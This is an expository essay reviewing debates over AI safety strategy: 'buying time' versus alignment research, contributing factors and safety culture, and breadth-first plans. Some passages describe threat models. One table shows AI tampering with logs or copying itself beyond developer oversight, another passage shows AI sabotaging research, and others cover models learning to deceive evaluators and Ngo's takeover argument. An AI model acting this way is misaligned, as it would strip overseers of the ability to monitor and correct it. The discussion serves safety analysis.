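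Linch's second reply was about incentives. If researchers found an alignment method that was as easy to install as a free software package, every major AI company would probably use it. Not building AGI, however, is against those companies' interests, and persuading them gets harder as more people's careers depend on building it. Emrik accepted this point but noted that a good argument can also reach more people in a larger industry. I think Linch's objection still stands, because the threshold of 1.2 days tells us how much delay is enough but not how hard it is to achieve.

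### Who should switch

Larsen and colleagues aimed their advice at people who were unlikely to become exceptional alignment researchers. They thought that 6 to 12 months of trying to solve alignment often shows whether someone has a reasonable chance, but admitted that feedback in the field is poor. They said it was fairly easy to tell who was in the top 10–20% of junior researchers, but extremely hard to tell who within the top 10% would become exceptional. If the best researchers really are worth a hundred others, mistakenly persuading even one of them to leave alignment research would be a large loss.

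Larsen and colleagues expected buying time to depend less on exceptional talent than alignment research does. They thought typical participants in SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, could write a paper like Langosco's or run a good event, but would not come up with a major new idea in alignment. The essay's graph of impact by percentile for both kinds of work illustrates this belief and is not based on data. They conceded that the comparison depends on the project, since designing a good evaluation might take rarer talent than running an interpretability experiment.

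Emrik doubted the general claim because buying time depends on social influence, and people who already have influence tend to gain more of it, so a few people may account for most of the impact there too. Another commenter noticed that the skills the essay lists for buying time, such as designing experiments and building on other people's ideas, are mostly those of a good experimental researcher, and warned that if such people leave alignment research, the theorists will have nobody to test their ideas.

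Larsen and colleagues also considered the objection that problems get solved by people who try to solve them, not by people who hope somebody else will do it later. They answered that researchers with promising ideas should carry on, and that the delay would help them too. The people they most wanted to switch to buying time had no promising ideas after years of trying, or had good evidence that they were worse at alignment than others.

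### When the work is done badly

The multiplier applies to mistakes as well. A failed alignment project usually wastes the time of the people who worked on it, but an outreach campaign that brings AGI forward by two weeks takes two weeks from each of 300 researchers, or about 11.5 researcher-years in total.

Habryka, who commented on the essay by Larsen and colleagues on the discussion site LessWrong, expected this kind of harm to be common. Buying time was a high priority for Habryka too, but they thought the world would get a lot worse if more people followed the essay's advice. People who hear how powerful AGI will be often want to help build it so that they have a say in how others use it. In Habryka's view, safety-minded people who had joined AI companies to gain influence had mostly helped those companies build AGI faster. Vague concern about safety can also produce bad rules, which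 Habryka compared to environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power.

Other worries were about the alignment community. People who want political power are tempted to exaggerate or lie, and newcomers who spend their first years convincing others may never examine the arguments properly. Researchers who want to reach a wider audience may distort their ideas to fit the usual form of a machine-learning paper and leave readers confused about what would make AI safe. Habryka thought skilled people could avoid these problems but predicted that the vast majority of attempts would do harm. One commenter pointed out that few of the essay's proposals involve going around convincing people, and that the essay warns of serious risks.

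Jan Kulveit objected that anyone a single post could persuade to leave technical work for strategy was probably a poor fit for difficult strategic work. He thought the essay had largely reinvented AI governance without drawing on what people in that field already knew, and he feared an influx of people who understood neither the technical problem nor the strategic one. His argument applies to almost any public call for people to change careers, and some of those who switch will learn. Mau suggested that newcomers start with at least ten hours of reading and ten of conversation, which is a small amount of time to spend on avoiding basic mistakes.

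In a comment on *Ways to buy time*, Rohin Shah wrote that he had asked at least 19 people to make a case for working on AI alignment, and only two gave one that he didn't find clearly flawed. Many of the others could not explain why a more capable version of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows instructions, would not just keep doing what its users wanted. He estimated that about 50 people in the world could pass his test. He concluded that wide-scale outreach would spread mostly bad arguments, and that even if these slowed AI down, they would do so by creating "a mass delusion of incorrect beliefs".

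The sample was small and Shah was the only judge. Another commenter replied that people can do useful technical research without being able to defend every part of the case for it, and thought one to three months of preparation might be enough to pass. Shah agreed with the first point, but doubted that most people who wanted to do outreach would prepare that thoroughly. He liked the proposals for standards and supporting safety teams, but thought people should pursue them by joining those teams, which know what their companies could realistically adopt.

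*Ways to buy time* accepts many of Habryka's concerns, repeats the warning about distorted papers, and asks readers to contact Larsen and colleagues before doing anything risky. It also says that the most people should work on the projects with the least potential for harm. These concessions fit the technical projects on its list well, but they weaken the case for mass outreach, because its own conditions for outreach (a strong grasp of the arguments, good interpersonal skills, caution and judgement, and well-informed advisers) rule out most people.

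Technical work can also do harm, by speeding up AI. On the EA Forum, Clarke argued that a failed alignment project has about as much effect as a year spent on web development, whereas clumsy outreach can make AI researchers hostile to later approaches. RobertM answered that quite a few advances in capabilities had come from work that began as alignment research, and named OpenAI as the most obvious example.

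### If only some companies slow down

A company that believes it is in a race may refuse to slow down even if it is worried, so Larsen and colleagues hoped to reach several companies at once. They thought companies race largely because each fears the others will use AI irresponsibly or fail to align it, and that meetings that build trust could weaken this motive. That account leaves out profit, which gives a company a reason to race even against competitors it trusts.

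Mau also warned that ambitious agreements between competing companies could violate antitrust law, even when their purpose is safety. Mau proposed changing the law or its enforcement, or coordinating through a standards-setting organisation, which tends to be more acceptable.

A slowdown among cautious companies might also let a less cautious one build AGI first. Larsen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors, but they weren't confident. They preferred measures that slow everyone, such as a general reduction in publishing, and thought newer companies might adopt practices such as outside audits. They also thought most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment at all, so they were willing to accept a somewhat lower chance that the company that builds AGI will use a solution in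 exchange for a higher chance that one exists. Larsen considered this trade-off the strongest argument against buying time.

### Time now and time at the end

The inequality gives every day of delay equal weight, but Larsen and colleagues placed far more value on days in "end time", the period just before dangerous AI arrives, when the systems to be made safe already largely exist. Researchers in that period could study something close to the real design instead of guessing at it. They could also use AI assistants, which might make a year of alignment research 5 to 10 times as valuable as a year in 2022. At that rate, the threshold for an average researcher falls from 1.2 days to about three to six hours of end time.

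A commenter asked what it could mean for extra time to come "later", given that any delay moves the date of AGI. The timing of the delay determines which systems researchers can work with during it. Suppose AGI is ten years away. If companies do no capabilities research for the next year, AGI arrives in eleven years, and researchers spend the extra year with today's models. If companies work at full speed and then hold back a nearly finished system for a year, AGI arrives at the same time, but researchers spend the extra year with that system.

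Mau pointed out that the phrase "buying time" hides this difference, and that slowing down now could even reduce the end time available. Imagine that a cautious company is six months ahead of a careless competitor:

- If the cautious company pauses for six months now, the competitor catches up. Both reach AGI six months after the cautious company would have reached it, and the cautious company has no lead left.
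- If the cautious company keeps going and pauses just before AGI, the competitor still reaches AGI on that same later date. But the cautious company has had six months to study a nearly finished system.

Both pauses postpone AGI by six months, and the second gives researchers much better material. But it depends on the lead lasting for years and on the company then stopping. Someone who doubts either might reasonably prefer to pause now.

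Zach Stein-Perlman developed the distinction in a series of posts in 2023, under the name "crunch time". In *Slowing AI*, he wrote that "slowing AI" is often a bad description of the real goal, which includes extending crunch time and especially slowing the riskiest work. His notes on *Stopping dangerous AI ideal lab behavior* use a simple model with a single critical release. In that model, how much companies slow down near the end depends on how far ahead the safety-conscious companies are and on coordination among the leading companies.

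In the post on crunch time in *Slowing AI*, he argued that policies which slow dangerous AI today would mostly make similar policies more likely in future, so he did not think that buying time now usually uses up time later. The two conflict when a leading company can choose whether to use up its lead now or later. A law that slows every company equally leaves the cautious ones as far ahead as before, so people who want to buy time can support it without giving up end time. Persuading the most receptive company to pause alone may be easier, but it carries the greatest risk of wasting the lead.

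The advice to save time for the end also assumes that people will recognise the end when it comes. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a later essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, divides the problem into stages. At each stage, developers need enough time to make sure the AI systems they build next won't destroy humanity. The author agrees that AI systems that do alignment research could help a lot. But if an early stage can go fatally wrong, a company that saves all its spare time for the last stage may never reach it.

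## The objection that one frame hides many causes

In a comment posted as TW123, Thomas Woodside agreed with much of the essay by Larsen and colleagues. He said that, all else equal, it would be good to have longer before AGI arrives, and he wanted AI companies to coordinate more and pay more attention to safety. But he thought these changes were worth having for several reasons, and that the essay had reduced them to one, giving researchers more time to solve the problem.

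The comment is about 300 words long and contains four claims, any of which could be true if the others were false:

- Safety improves by degrees. Unless someone proves mathematically that an AI system will be beneficial, which Woodside thought highly unlikely, people can always do more to make it reliable. The moment when they have "solved the problem" never comes.
- Coordination between companies and concern inside them matter largely because they lead companies to adopt safety methods and pay for them. The essay treats these as side benefits, and Woodside wanted to treat them as main ones.
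- Highly reliable AI won't come only from the people who post on LessWrong, who are few and have little money. The large AI companies could spend much more on safety than they do. So could governments, though they might spend it badly.
- The choice of "buying time" as the frame to backchain from illustrates a problem with backchaining. "Improving contributing factors", a term from the study of complex systems, is a better and less reductive frame.

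Nobody replied to the claim about backchaining. The thread has 51 comments, a few of them deleted, and the only remaining reply to Woodside's objection was about the word "solve".

### Whether anyone can "solve" safety

The commenter who gave that answer was confused about why this was an objection. The commenter thought Larsen and colleagues should say what they mean by solving the problem, but that a simple definition would do, such as a less than 10% chance of AI killing more than a billion people within five years of AGI. Woodside accepted that such a definition would be fine but found "solving" a very odd word for it. In his experience, people who use the word have only a vague idea of what they mean and have lost sight of the many separate problems on which progress is gradual.

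A threshold makes "solved" precise but ignores differences in risk on either side of it. Under this one, a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 0.1% chance both count as solved, while cutting the chance from 60% to 11% doesn't count as progress. The case for delay doesn't need a threshold, though. If another year of research would lower the risk by two percentage points, that is a reason to delay, whether or not anyone declares the problem solved.

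The point about degrees therefore does little by itself to weaken the proposal. It matters more as a reminder of what people leave out when they talk about solutions. People who think of a solution as something researchers discover can easily underestimate the work of getting every company to install it, checking that it still works on next year's model, and stopping managers from switching it off to save money. Larsen and colleagues did recognise that companies might not use a solution, but they were more worried about not having one. Someone who shares that worry could accept everything Woodside said about the word "solve" and still want to buy time.

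### Which benefit comes first

Larsen and colleagues did list the benefits that Woodside cared about, under the heading "Benefits other than buying time". They expected worried companies to accept a higher "alignment tax" (the extra cost of building a system safely), decide against releasing some dangerous systems, and move some of their capabilities researchers into alignment.

Larsen and colleagues estimated how likely companies were to adopt safety measures without such changes. Holden Karnofsky had described a set of measures that a company could use if it built AGI very soon. If OpenAI or DeepMind built AGI in the next few years, Larsen and colleagues put the chance that the company would actually use each measure at about 20%. Somebody had already thought of these measures, so giving alignment researchers more time would not do much to get them used. The figure is a guess, but it comes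 from the people Woodside was arguing with, and it supports his point about adoption.

Larsen and colleagues anticipated part of his objection in a disclaimer in their essay. They said that "buying time" wasn't the only way to categorise the interventions and invited readers to look for others. They chose it partly because they thought that, for nearly all the interventions, most of the benefit came from the extra time. The exception was evaluations and demonstrations of failure, whose main benefit might be stopping a company from releasing the system that would have ended the world. They also chose the frame because it was useful for backchaining, while some alternatives were too narrow. "Outreach to the ML community", for example, leaves out some work on governance.

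Neither reason answers Woodside. That most of the benefit comes from extra time is the very thing he disputed, and Larsen and colleagues never compared its size with that of the other benefits. *Ways to buy time* repeats the claim and says that the arguments for it will not appear there. Their complaint about narrow frames doesn't touch "improving contributing factors" either, since that frame is much broader than theirs. (It may be too broad, which is a separate problem.)

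One commenter was excited by many of the same interventions, but mostly for reasons other than buying time. They expected delay to be hard because it means stopping many organisations from doing something they have strong incentives to do. They thought doubling the alignment community would be relatively easy because it was so small. They also liked that people with different views of the problem could support the interventions, though those people might rank them differently. Another reader was puzzled that the list of other benefits didn't include field-building, since papers like Langosco's would help recruit researchers.

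A different ranking would change what people do. Someone who wants delay will prioritize a meeting with the heads of two leading companies over a paper for graduate students, and someone who wants a bigger field may do the reverse. The aim also affects how people do the same job. An evaluation meant to cause delay has to produce a result alarming enough to stop a release. One meant to get companies to adopt a safety method has to show engineers what is wrong and whether the method fixes it.

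### Direct and diffuse impact

Woodside took "improving contributing factors" from his work earlier in 2022 with Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, where Woodside also worked. Hendrycks and Woodside argued that people in AI safety pay too much attention to direct impact, meaning impact through a short, simple and deterministic chain of causes. When someone proposes a research project, others tend to ask how it directly reduces the risk of extinction. They considered this question well-intentioned but thought it left out diffuse impact, which comes through causes that are remote or indirect, or whose effects are out of proportion to their size.

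Their examples, offered explicitly as evidence of the limits of backchaining, come mostly from outside AI. Fewer children die in richer countries, but one usually can't credit a particular child's survival to economic growth. A smoker may never get cancer, and one who does might have got it anyway, yet avoiding cigarettes is clearly a good way to avoid cancer. Nobody can say that a student answered one multiple-choice question correctly because their IQ was above a certain number, although intelligence strongly affects the total score. In each case the factor changes how often something happens, so someone looking for a chain leading to one particular event will miss its effect.

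Statisticians can measure these effects because they have data on a great many children, smokers and students. Hendrycks and Woodside admitted that AI safety has nothing comparable. Nobody has the time to run randomised trials of things that might prevent human extinction, and an extinction would be the last observation anyone made. They proposed to rely on factors that had repeatedly helped in similar situations. They drew up a list from researchers who study accidents in dangerous technologies, including Charles Perrow, Todd La Porte and Nancy Leveson. It has fourteen items, which fall roughly into five groups:

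| Group | Factors |
| --- | --- |
| Outside pressure | Laws and internal rules; the views of the public and of powerful people; competitors with lower standards |
| Incentives and money | Pressure to deliver quickly; rewards for speed and retaliation against whistleblowers; the safety team's budget and computing power; its size; the cost of making a system safe |
| Attention | Too many false alarms; fewer inspections and less maintenance |
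| Design | Overlapping defences; backups; the ability to fail gracefully |
| Culture | The organisation's or field's general attitude to safety |

They added some societal factors, such as how well people reason, how seriously they take unlikely disasters, and whether malevolent people gain power.

According to Hendrycks and Woodside, Leveson considers safety culture the most important contributing factor to fix. Woodside defended safety culture in a second exchange in the thread, with Habryka, who had argued that making the world more concerned about safety would do little to make AI companies slower or more sensible. Woodside agreed that vague concern was of little use, but he meant specific habits. People with a good safety culture worry about kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet and distrust simple explanations of what went wrong. They watch their systems for odd behaviour, adapt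 quickly to surprises, and let news of a problem travel outside the usual reporting lines.

A careful company can adopt these habits without slowing down and losing its lead to a careless one, which is why Woodside thought they would help in almost any strategic situation. They are also the best example of what Larsen and colleagues' frame would leave out, because someone who backchains from "more time" has no reason to look for changes that don't affect the speed of AI development.

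Habryka answered that "the real safety culture is just 'sanity'". He thought it was futile to ask for more care about safety if the people in charge can't follow a long argument or have strong incentives to ignore it. He was more interested in helping researchers see the effects of their actions, which he thought was worth doing even though it might also make them better at building AGI. The habits on Woodside's list have a similar drawback. A company that notices faults early and adapts quickly will probably build powerful systems faster, so safety culture may not leave the speed of development unchanged. Woodside essentially agreed about sanity, but found it strange to discount the resources that a company provides once its leaders say they support safety.

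### Accidents without a root cause

Safety engineers used to analyse accidents in a way that resembles backchaining. They traced the chain of events that led to an accident and looked for a root cause. Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT who moved into safety engineering, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that this is a mistake because safety is a property of a whole system and no disaster has a single root cause.

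Suppose a company releases a model that helps someone make a weapon, and investigators find that an engineer misread a test result. Leveson would have them look at the people and processes that should have caught the error. Perhaps the engineer had two days for a job that needed ten, colleagues had stopped reading warnings because the last thirty were false, and the regulator had nobody who could interpret the test. If the company only retrains the engineer, these problems will remain, and a different mistake could cause the next accident.

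Her main tool is a diagram of who controls what. A controller can be a person, a company or a government department, and to keep something safe it has to be able to sense, understand, decide and act. In 2026, a researcher at the Future of Life Foundation applied this to loss of control over AI, having done similar work at the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2024. Each of the four abilities suggests a different kind of failure:

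| Ability | How it could fail |
| --- | --- |
| Sensing | Someone tampers with the logs a developer relies on, or an AI copies itself to a place where the developer has no logs |
| Understanding | A regulator has too few people to analyse what it learns |
| Deciding | Lobbyists win over the regulator, which then doesn't use the powers it has |
| Acting | The public loses the economic or political power to press for a change |

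The controllers form a hierarchy, with an AI system at the bottom, then the teams that develop and monitor it, then company leaders, and finally regulators, courts, insurers and the public at the top. AI is unusual because it can act on every level that is supposed to control it. It could sabotage research, help a company lobby, or spread propaganda among voters.

Some of these effects reinforce themselves. If a company automates its research, it has fewer employees who could scrutinize the work or blow the whistle. The few people still in charge are easier to deceive or pressure, and they may then hand more of the work to AI. On this account, people would lose control through a series of such steps, which might include a containment failure, a rash decision to deploy a system, a bad law, or a missed chance to pass a good one.

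This analysis shows where oversight could fail but not how likely each failure is, so it isn't enough to decide which one to work on first. But it does show a benefit of delay that the inequality in the case for buying time leaves out. AI changes faster than regulators react, so a year's delay would give them another year to catch up. That could be valuable even if alignment researchers discovered nothing.

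### Backchaining, or backchaining from one aim

Much of Woodside's objection applies only to the aim that Larsen and colleagues started from. Suppose a planner starts from "AI development turns out well" and asks what has to come before it. Somebody has to find safety methods that work, companies have to use them, and somebody has to pay for the work. The first requires research time, and the others require coordination and concern among company leaders. Ordinary backchaining thus produces most of what Woodside wanted, with "more time" as one branch. Larsen and colleagues started from that branch, so contributions to the good outcome by other routes became side benefits.

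Their summary was broader than the label "buying time" because it included concern inside companies and concrete measures as aims, along with delay. A researcher who took all three aims seriously would have found in them much of what Woodside was asking for. They narrowed the summary by calling all three "buying time" and treating the first two mainly as ways to gain more time.

Hendrycks and Woodside also backchained in their advice on safety culture, working back from the goal of making safety a norm among AI researchers. They thought it unrealistic to try to achieve this straight away. Researchers would first have to accept the arguments about risk and have clear, low-risk tasks to work on. That would require funding, workshops, prizes, and ways to measure progress. They concluded that the main obstacle was a shortage of interesting tasks that researchers could start on immediately.

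The smoking example is a bigger problem for the method itself. In the exercise on the large sheet of paper, the planner checks whether each item is needed for the next step and considers deleting any that isn't. A contributing factor will usually fail this test. Many smokers never get cancer, so a planner who worked back from "I don't get cancer" and applied the rule strictly would cross out "don't smoke". Likewise, a company with a terrible safety culture might still hold back a dangerous model because a regulator happened to call that week. A planner can avoid this problem by asking what would make each step more likely, as well as what the step needs.

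Backchaining can also undervalue a factor that affects many steps slightly. In the example of a developer holding back a dangerous model, four steps with an 80% chance each gave a total of about 41%. Suppose that a better safety culture raises the chances of the last three (running the test, believing the result and accepting the cost) to 90%. The total becomes

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.58.

Raising any one step from 80% to 90% would bring the total only to about 46%. A planner who studies each branch separately may see three small improvements, each less exciting than a new test, and miss that one change would produce all three. The tree can show a cause that several branches share if the planner looks for one, but the usual procedure doesn't prompt them to.

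Feedback is harder to represent. Suppose a city wants less traffic congestion. Fewer cars per lane would reduce congestion, and more lanes would mean fewer cars per lane, so the city builds a highway. Both steps are correct if nothing else changes, but the highway attracts new drivers and congestion ends up worse than before. A tree of conditions has no natural way to represent an effect that changes its own cause, so a planner can check every link and still have a plan that fails.

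### Whether anyone can control a complex system

The highway is one of the examples Jacob Steinhardt used in 2023 to argue that complex systems are hard to control. Hendrycks had been a PhD student in Steinhardt's lab, and Woodside gave Steinhardt feedback on the argument. Steinhardt was writing about systems whose many parts adapt to their surroundings and to one another, and he counted financial markets, ecosystems and large neural networks among them. He argued that straightforward attempts to control such systems tend to have unintended consequences. In one example, a park introduces a predator to deal with an invasive species, and the predator eats the native animals too. In another, a government runs a conservation campaign, and fashion brands use the message to sell clothes. Steinhardt disclosed that GPT-4 had produced the examples, and he presented them without data, so they illustrate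 his argument more than they support it.

A commenter called the argument somewhat circular, because people partly define complexity by how hard a system is to understand. This seems unfair to Steinhardt, whose definition mentions interaction and adaptation but not difficulty. The commenter's better criticism was that most of the examples describe only one attempt at control. A city that sees its highway fill up can learn from that and try charging drivers next. Since complex systems respond to what people do to them, repeated attempts should produce information about what works.

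A post on the blog The Roots of Progress goes further and argues that people can master complex systems without being able to predict them. Engineers can't predict the next flood, but they can work out how high a hundred-year flood would be and build the levee higher. Surgeons don't know which germs will land on a scalpel, but the autoclave will kill any that do.

Both sides have used epidemics as examples. Steinhardt pointed out that for part of the pandemic, each infected person passed the virus on to about one other almost regardless of policy, because people became careless when cases fell and cautious when they rose. A commenter on the work by Hendrycks and Woodside cited epidemic models as a case where scientists can break a complex system into parts and still describe it well. The commenter added that this requires equations that allow for feedback and yields only statistical predictions,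 and thought it would be very hard to do for a community of researchers.

All this is reassuring only to the extent that people get to try again. Levee engineers have records of past floods, and someone can rebuild a levee if they get its height wrong. Another commenter on Hendrycks and Woodside's work objected to the whole approach because safety engineers improve their systems over many attempts, while a misaligned AI might kill everyone the first time something goes seriously wrong. That worry is fair about the end of the process, since companies can't learn by trial and error how to handle an AI system that nobody can stop. It is much weaker about the earlier parts, where companies test and release models repeatedly and can learn whether their staff report problems or whether a certain rule makes managers hide bad results.

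Steinhardt did not conclude that people should give up on control. Among other things, he recommended supervising a model well from the start of its training rather than starting with careless evaluators and gradually improving them, because a model that learns to fool weak evaluators could get better at deception as the evaluators improve. This is a specific intervention with a short causal chain, and he arrived at it by thinking about feedback.

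His argument that complexity is a reason to distrust backchains also applies to plans to improve contributing factors, such as those that helped in nuclear power stations. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, warns that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects. An attempt to improve safety culture is one such intervention, and it could end as the conservation campaign did, with companies advertising their safety teams but changing very little.

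### Choosing from a list of factors

The list of fourteen factors doesn't show how much each factor affects the outcome, how hard or expensive it is to change, or how much one more person could add. A donor deciding how to spend a million dollars, or a researcher choosing a career, needs to know this. The only ranking is Leveson's judgement that safety culture matters most. Her judgement deserves some weight because she has advised on dangerous technologies in many industries, but the systems in those industries did not try to mislead the people running them.

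Hendrycks and Woodside's examples show why a cause's importance alone can't determine whether to work on it. Wealth, a diffuse cause, has a larger overall effect on child mortality than vaccines do, but a small charity can't make a country noticeably richer and may save far more children directly by paying for vaccines. Smoking is a good target because doctors know roughly how much harm it does and a person can stop. Safety culture at AI companies is probably somewhere between wealth and smoking in how easily it can be changed, since a senior manager can change it and an outsider mostly can't.

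Commenters on Hendrycks and Woodside's work raised related problems. One asked what incentives would make competing companies adopt a safety culture, and who would enforce it, given that a company that spent more on safety might fall behind one that spent the money on capabilities. The commenter who had mentioned epidemic models said the work itself treats a complex system as separate headings and bullet points. The list doesn't show how the factors affect one another, which is what matters most according to the theory. For example, a larger safety team may raise more false alarms, and strict rules may increase pressure on staff to hide problems.

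"Buying time" gave Larsen and colleagues a quantity to reason with, the number of days of delay. Their comparison of delay with alignment research left a lot out, but critics could point out what was missing. By contrast, it would be hard to work out a break-even point for "improve safety culture", or to show that a particular project had failed to reach it.

Hendrycks and Woodside recognised a version of this danger, warning that research less directly connected to its purpose may drift away from it, especially if the researchers don't care much about the original goal. Even researchers who were first worried about extinction may come to care about a proxy that no longer has anything to do with the risk. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a similar problem with sparse autoencoders.

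They still thought that less direct work was sometimes the better choice. For example, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, seems more relevant to advanced AI agents than supervised learning, in which it learns from labelled examples. But in 2022 they judged the problems specific to reinforcement learning to be much less tractable, so a researcher might achieve more by studying supervised learning. This is still an argument about what would help most with future AI agents, and it requires some idea of how results in one area would carry over to the other.

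To address drift, they proposed that researchers and funders who care about extinction keep checking that the work is relevant. In a later comment about the Center for AI Safety, given as his personal opinion, Woodside described a division of labour. Some people turn vague worries into well-defined problems, and funders reward only relevant work. Other researchers can then compete to solve those problems because they are fun or prestigious, without thinking about extinction. Most of the field could work this way without ever drawing a causal chain. The people who choose the problems and award the money would still have to explain how a solution would make a catastrophe less likely, which requires reasoning backwards from the outcome they want.

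## Changes to the method that answer the objection

Nobody in the 2022 thread answered Woodside's claim that starting from a single frame hides many causes. Several people have proposed changes to the method that would partly answer it, but they were addressing other problems. The closest to a direct answer is a way of reasoning from failures, whose author worried that backchaining can make people fixate on one path. The other changes come from people who thought that safety plans needed too many things to go right, or who were trying to work out what research on AI governance is good for.

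One commenter on the essay by Larsen and colleagues agreed that "buying time" was not a very useful category, and sorted the work by what people would be doing. They put evaluations under technical research on understanding models, and coordination between companies under governance. They counted talking to AI researchers as outreach, whether the aim was to recruit them to alignment or to slow them down. Sorting projects this way avoids assuming in advance what each one's main benefit is, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

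### Several routes at every level

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* contrasts depth-first plans with breadth-first plans. A depth-first plan follows one sequence of steps from the present to safe superintelligence. Each step works only if some condition holds, so the plan fails if any condition is false. A breadth-first plan combines actions that depend on different conditions. For example, action X works if condition A is true, action Y works if B is true even when A is false, and action Z needs only C.

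If X, Y and Z are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, a plan that needs all three has a 12.5% chance of success, and a plan that needs at least one has an 87.5% chance.

The essay's main example of too little breadth is Google's safety plan of April 2025, although the author knew of no better plan from a leading AI company. The author counts eight conditions the plan depends on. For example, AI has to improve at a fairly predictable pace, and Google has to recognise which capabilities are dangerous and spend enough computing power on alignment even when other uses would be more profitable. If each of the eight has a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all eight holding is about 43%. The plan does have some breadth, because Google tries to train its models not to pursue harmful goals and separately tries to limit the damage if the training fails.

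The author also wants breadth inside each part of a plan, but thinks the branches at the top matter most because they carry the most probability. Breadth inside a plan can sometimes help more. Suppose a plan has two steps, each with a 60% chance of working, so the whole plan has a 36% chance. Adding a second complete plan of the same kind raises the total to about 59%. For the same amount of work, the planner could instead find one alternative for each step. If either version of the first step works with either version of the second, each step has an 84% chance, and the total is 0.84 × 0.84, or about 71%. However, parts of different AI plans are often incompatible. For example, a plan that bans training more powerful models can't also rely on those models to do its alignment research.

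According to the essay, the broadest published plan comes from Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Both work on MIRI's technical governance team. They describe four scenarios for how the world might respond to advanced AI:

- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work, and later use them to halt frontier development, possibly for decades.
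- **US National Project.** The US government races to build advanced AI first and tries to gain control over AI development everywhere.
- **Light-Touch.** Private companies carry on with little government interference, much as they did when Barnett and Scher were writing.
- **Threat of Sabotage.** Rival countries keep one another's AI projects slow by threatening to wreck them.

They rated how much of each major risk the scenarios involve. The ratings are their own judgements.

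| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The US National Project is a good example of a plan that works only if several things all go right. Barnett and Scher list seven things it must do. The United States must keep its lead, keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, avoid war, get past any limits on hardware or software, avoid building a misaligned system, turn its lead in AI into a decisive advantage over other countries, and avoid a power grab at home. If each has an 80% chance, multiplying them gives the project about a 21% chance of success.

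Threat of Sabotage has fewer conditions, but two of them are in tension. Security at AI projects must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the technology, yet weak enough for rival governments to see what the projects are doing and interfere.

According to the essay on breadth-first plans, Barnett and Scher are in effect saying that the halt depends on the fewest conditions, though the essay admits that they don't quite put it that way. They list "difficult to implement" among the halt's drawbacks. Counting conditions can also mislead, as a footnote in the essay recognises, because what matters is the chance that all of them hold. A plan with one condition that has a 10% chance of holding is worse than the project with seven conditions at 80% each.

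Unlike X, Y and Z, the four scenarios can't all be pursued at once, since the world can't both halt frontier AI and race to build it. Barnett and Scher don't want the world to try all four, and they call the last three "reckless and dangerous". They take a broad approach by preparing for whichever scenario comes about and looking for ways out of the bad ones. For example, the leaders of a national project might realise that their strategy is too dangerous and switch to a halt. Rivals who threaten sabotage might watch each other so closely that they end up with most of an off switch.

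This preparation produced about 400 research questions, and for the most important ones Barnett and Scher marked the scenarios in which an answer would help. Knowing how much computing power frontier systems require would help in all four scenarios. A way for governments to monitor the computing power they know about would help with a halt, a national project or a standoff based on sabotage. A planner who follows one branch at a time will tend to undervalue work that helps in several scenarios, which was part of Woodside's complaint. Marking the scenarios for each question shows which work this is. Barnett and Scher also graded each answer as very or moderately helpful in a scenario, but their list doesn't show how to divide money between the branches.

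A commenter on the breadth-first essay doubted that such a plan could exist. The commenter thought that nothing will help if a 16-hour training run can make an AI wildly superhuman without warning, and that otherwise people need a chain of AI systems in which each reliably aligns the next. The commenter wrote *P*(*x*, *y*, *t*) for the probability that humans and trusted AIs of capability *x* can align AIs of capability *y* if they spend time *t* on it. The chain works only if every link does, so ten links with a 95% chance each would have about a 60% chance of all working.

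This is a serious problem for any plan that ends in superintelligence, because different branches may all have to pass through the same chain. A halt delays the chain and allows a larger *t*, which is the benefit Larsen and colleagues had in mind. The value of breadth depends heavily on how far routes share their points of failure, and the 87.5% above assumed that they share none.

Another commenter was more interested in measures that take little effort and don't interfere with one another. Their example was writing stories in which AI systems behave well and giving those stories extra weight in training data. They thought this was unlikely to have a significant effect. But if twenty such measures each had an independent 1% chance of working, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one worked. Few people would think of these measures by backchaining from a single route, because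 none is necessary and each looks too weak to be a plan.

### Starting from the disaster

A person can also plan by asking how things will go wrong. Suppose a bomb is about to explode near some people. A backchainer might reason that nobody will be hurt if they defuse it, that they need to know about bombs to defuse it, and that they should therefore take a class in bomb disposal, which they don't have time for. Somebody who asks why the explosion would hurt people would instead list the steps that lead to the harm: the timer reaches zero and activates a diode, current flows from the battery into the explosive, bits of metal fly outwards, and the people are close by with nothing in between.

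Breaking any link in this story prevents the injuries. One can stop the timer, disable the diode, cut the circuit, move the people away, put a barrier in front of them, or give them armour. This is the logic of the breadth-first plan in reverse. A disaster that needs A, B and C does not happen if any of them fails, so a long chain of necessary steps helps the planner. If each of five links has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the disaster has a 59% chance of happening, and halving the chance for any one link halves the total.

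Evan Hubinger, from whom adamShimi learned backchaining to local search, mentored the author of this method too. The author applied it to a four-step argument by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher:

1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans.
2. The systems will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals.
3. Those goals will by default differ from what people want.
4. The systems will gain control of humanity's future.

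The next stage is to expand the steps that seem most doubtful. The author thought the second step was relatively uncertain and asked why training would produce goal-directed systems. One reason is that training reinforces behaviour that accomplishes a task well, and another is that pursuing goals is useful for many tasks. Researchers could therefore ask whether developers can set up training to produce systems without such goals, and whether there are valuable tasks for which such goals don't help. Predicting data may be one of these tasks, so people might get a lot of use out of an AI that only predicts scientific results.

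The third step can be split in a similar way, into the claims that complicated goals are hard to instil without small errors and that any error leaves the system misaligned. Researchers could therefore look for designs that tolerate errors, such as an AI that lets people correct it, or for simple goals that are safe, such as imitating humans. A single project may weaken several links in the argument. In debate, for example, AI systems argue before a human judge, and the goal of winning might be harmless and limited in scope.

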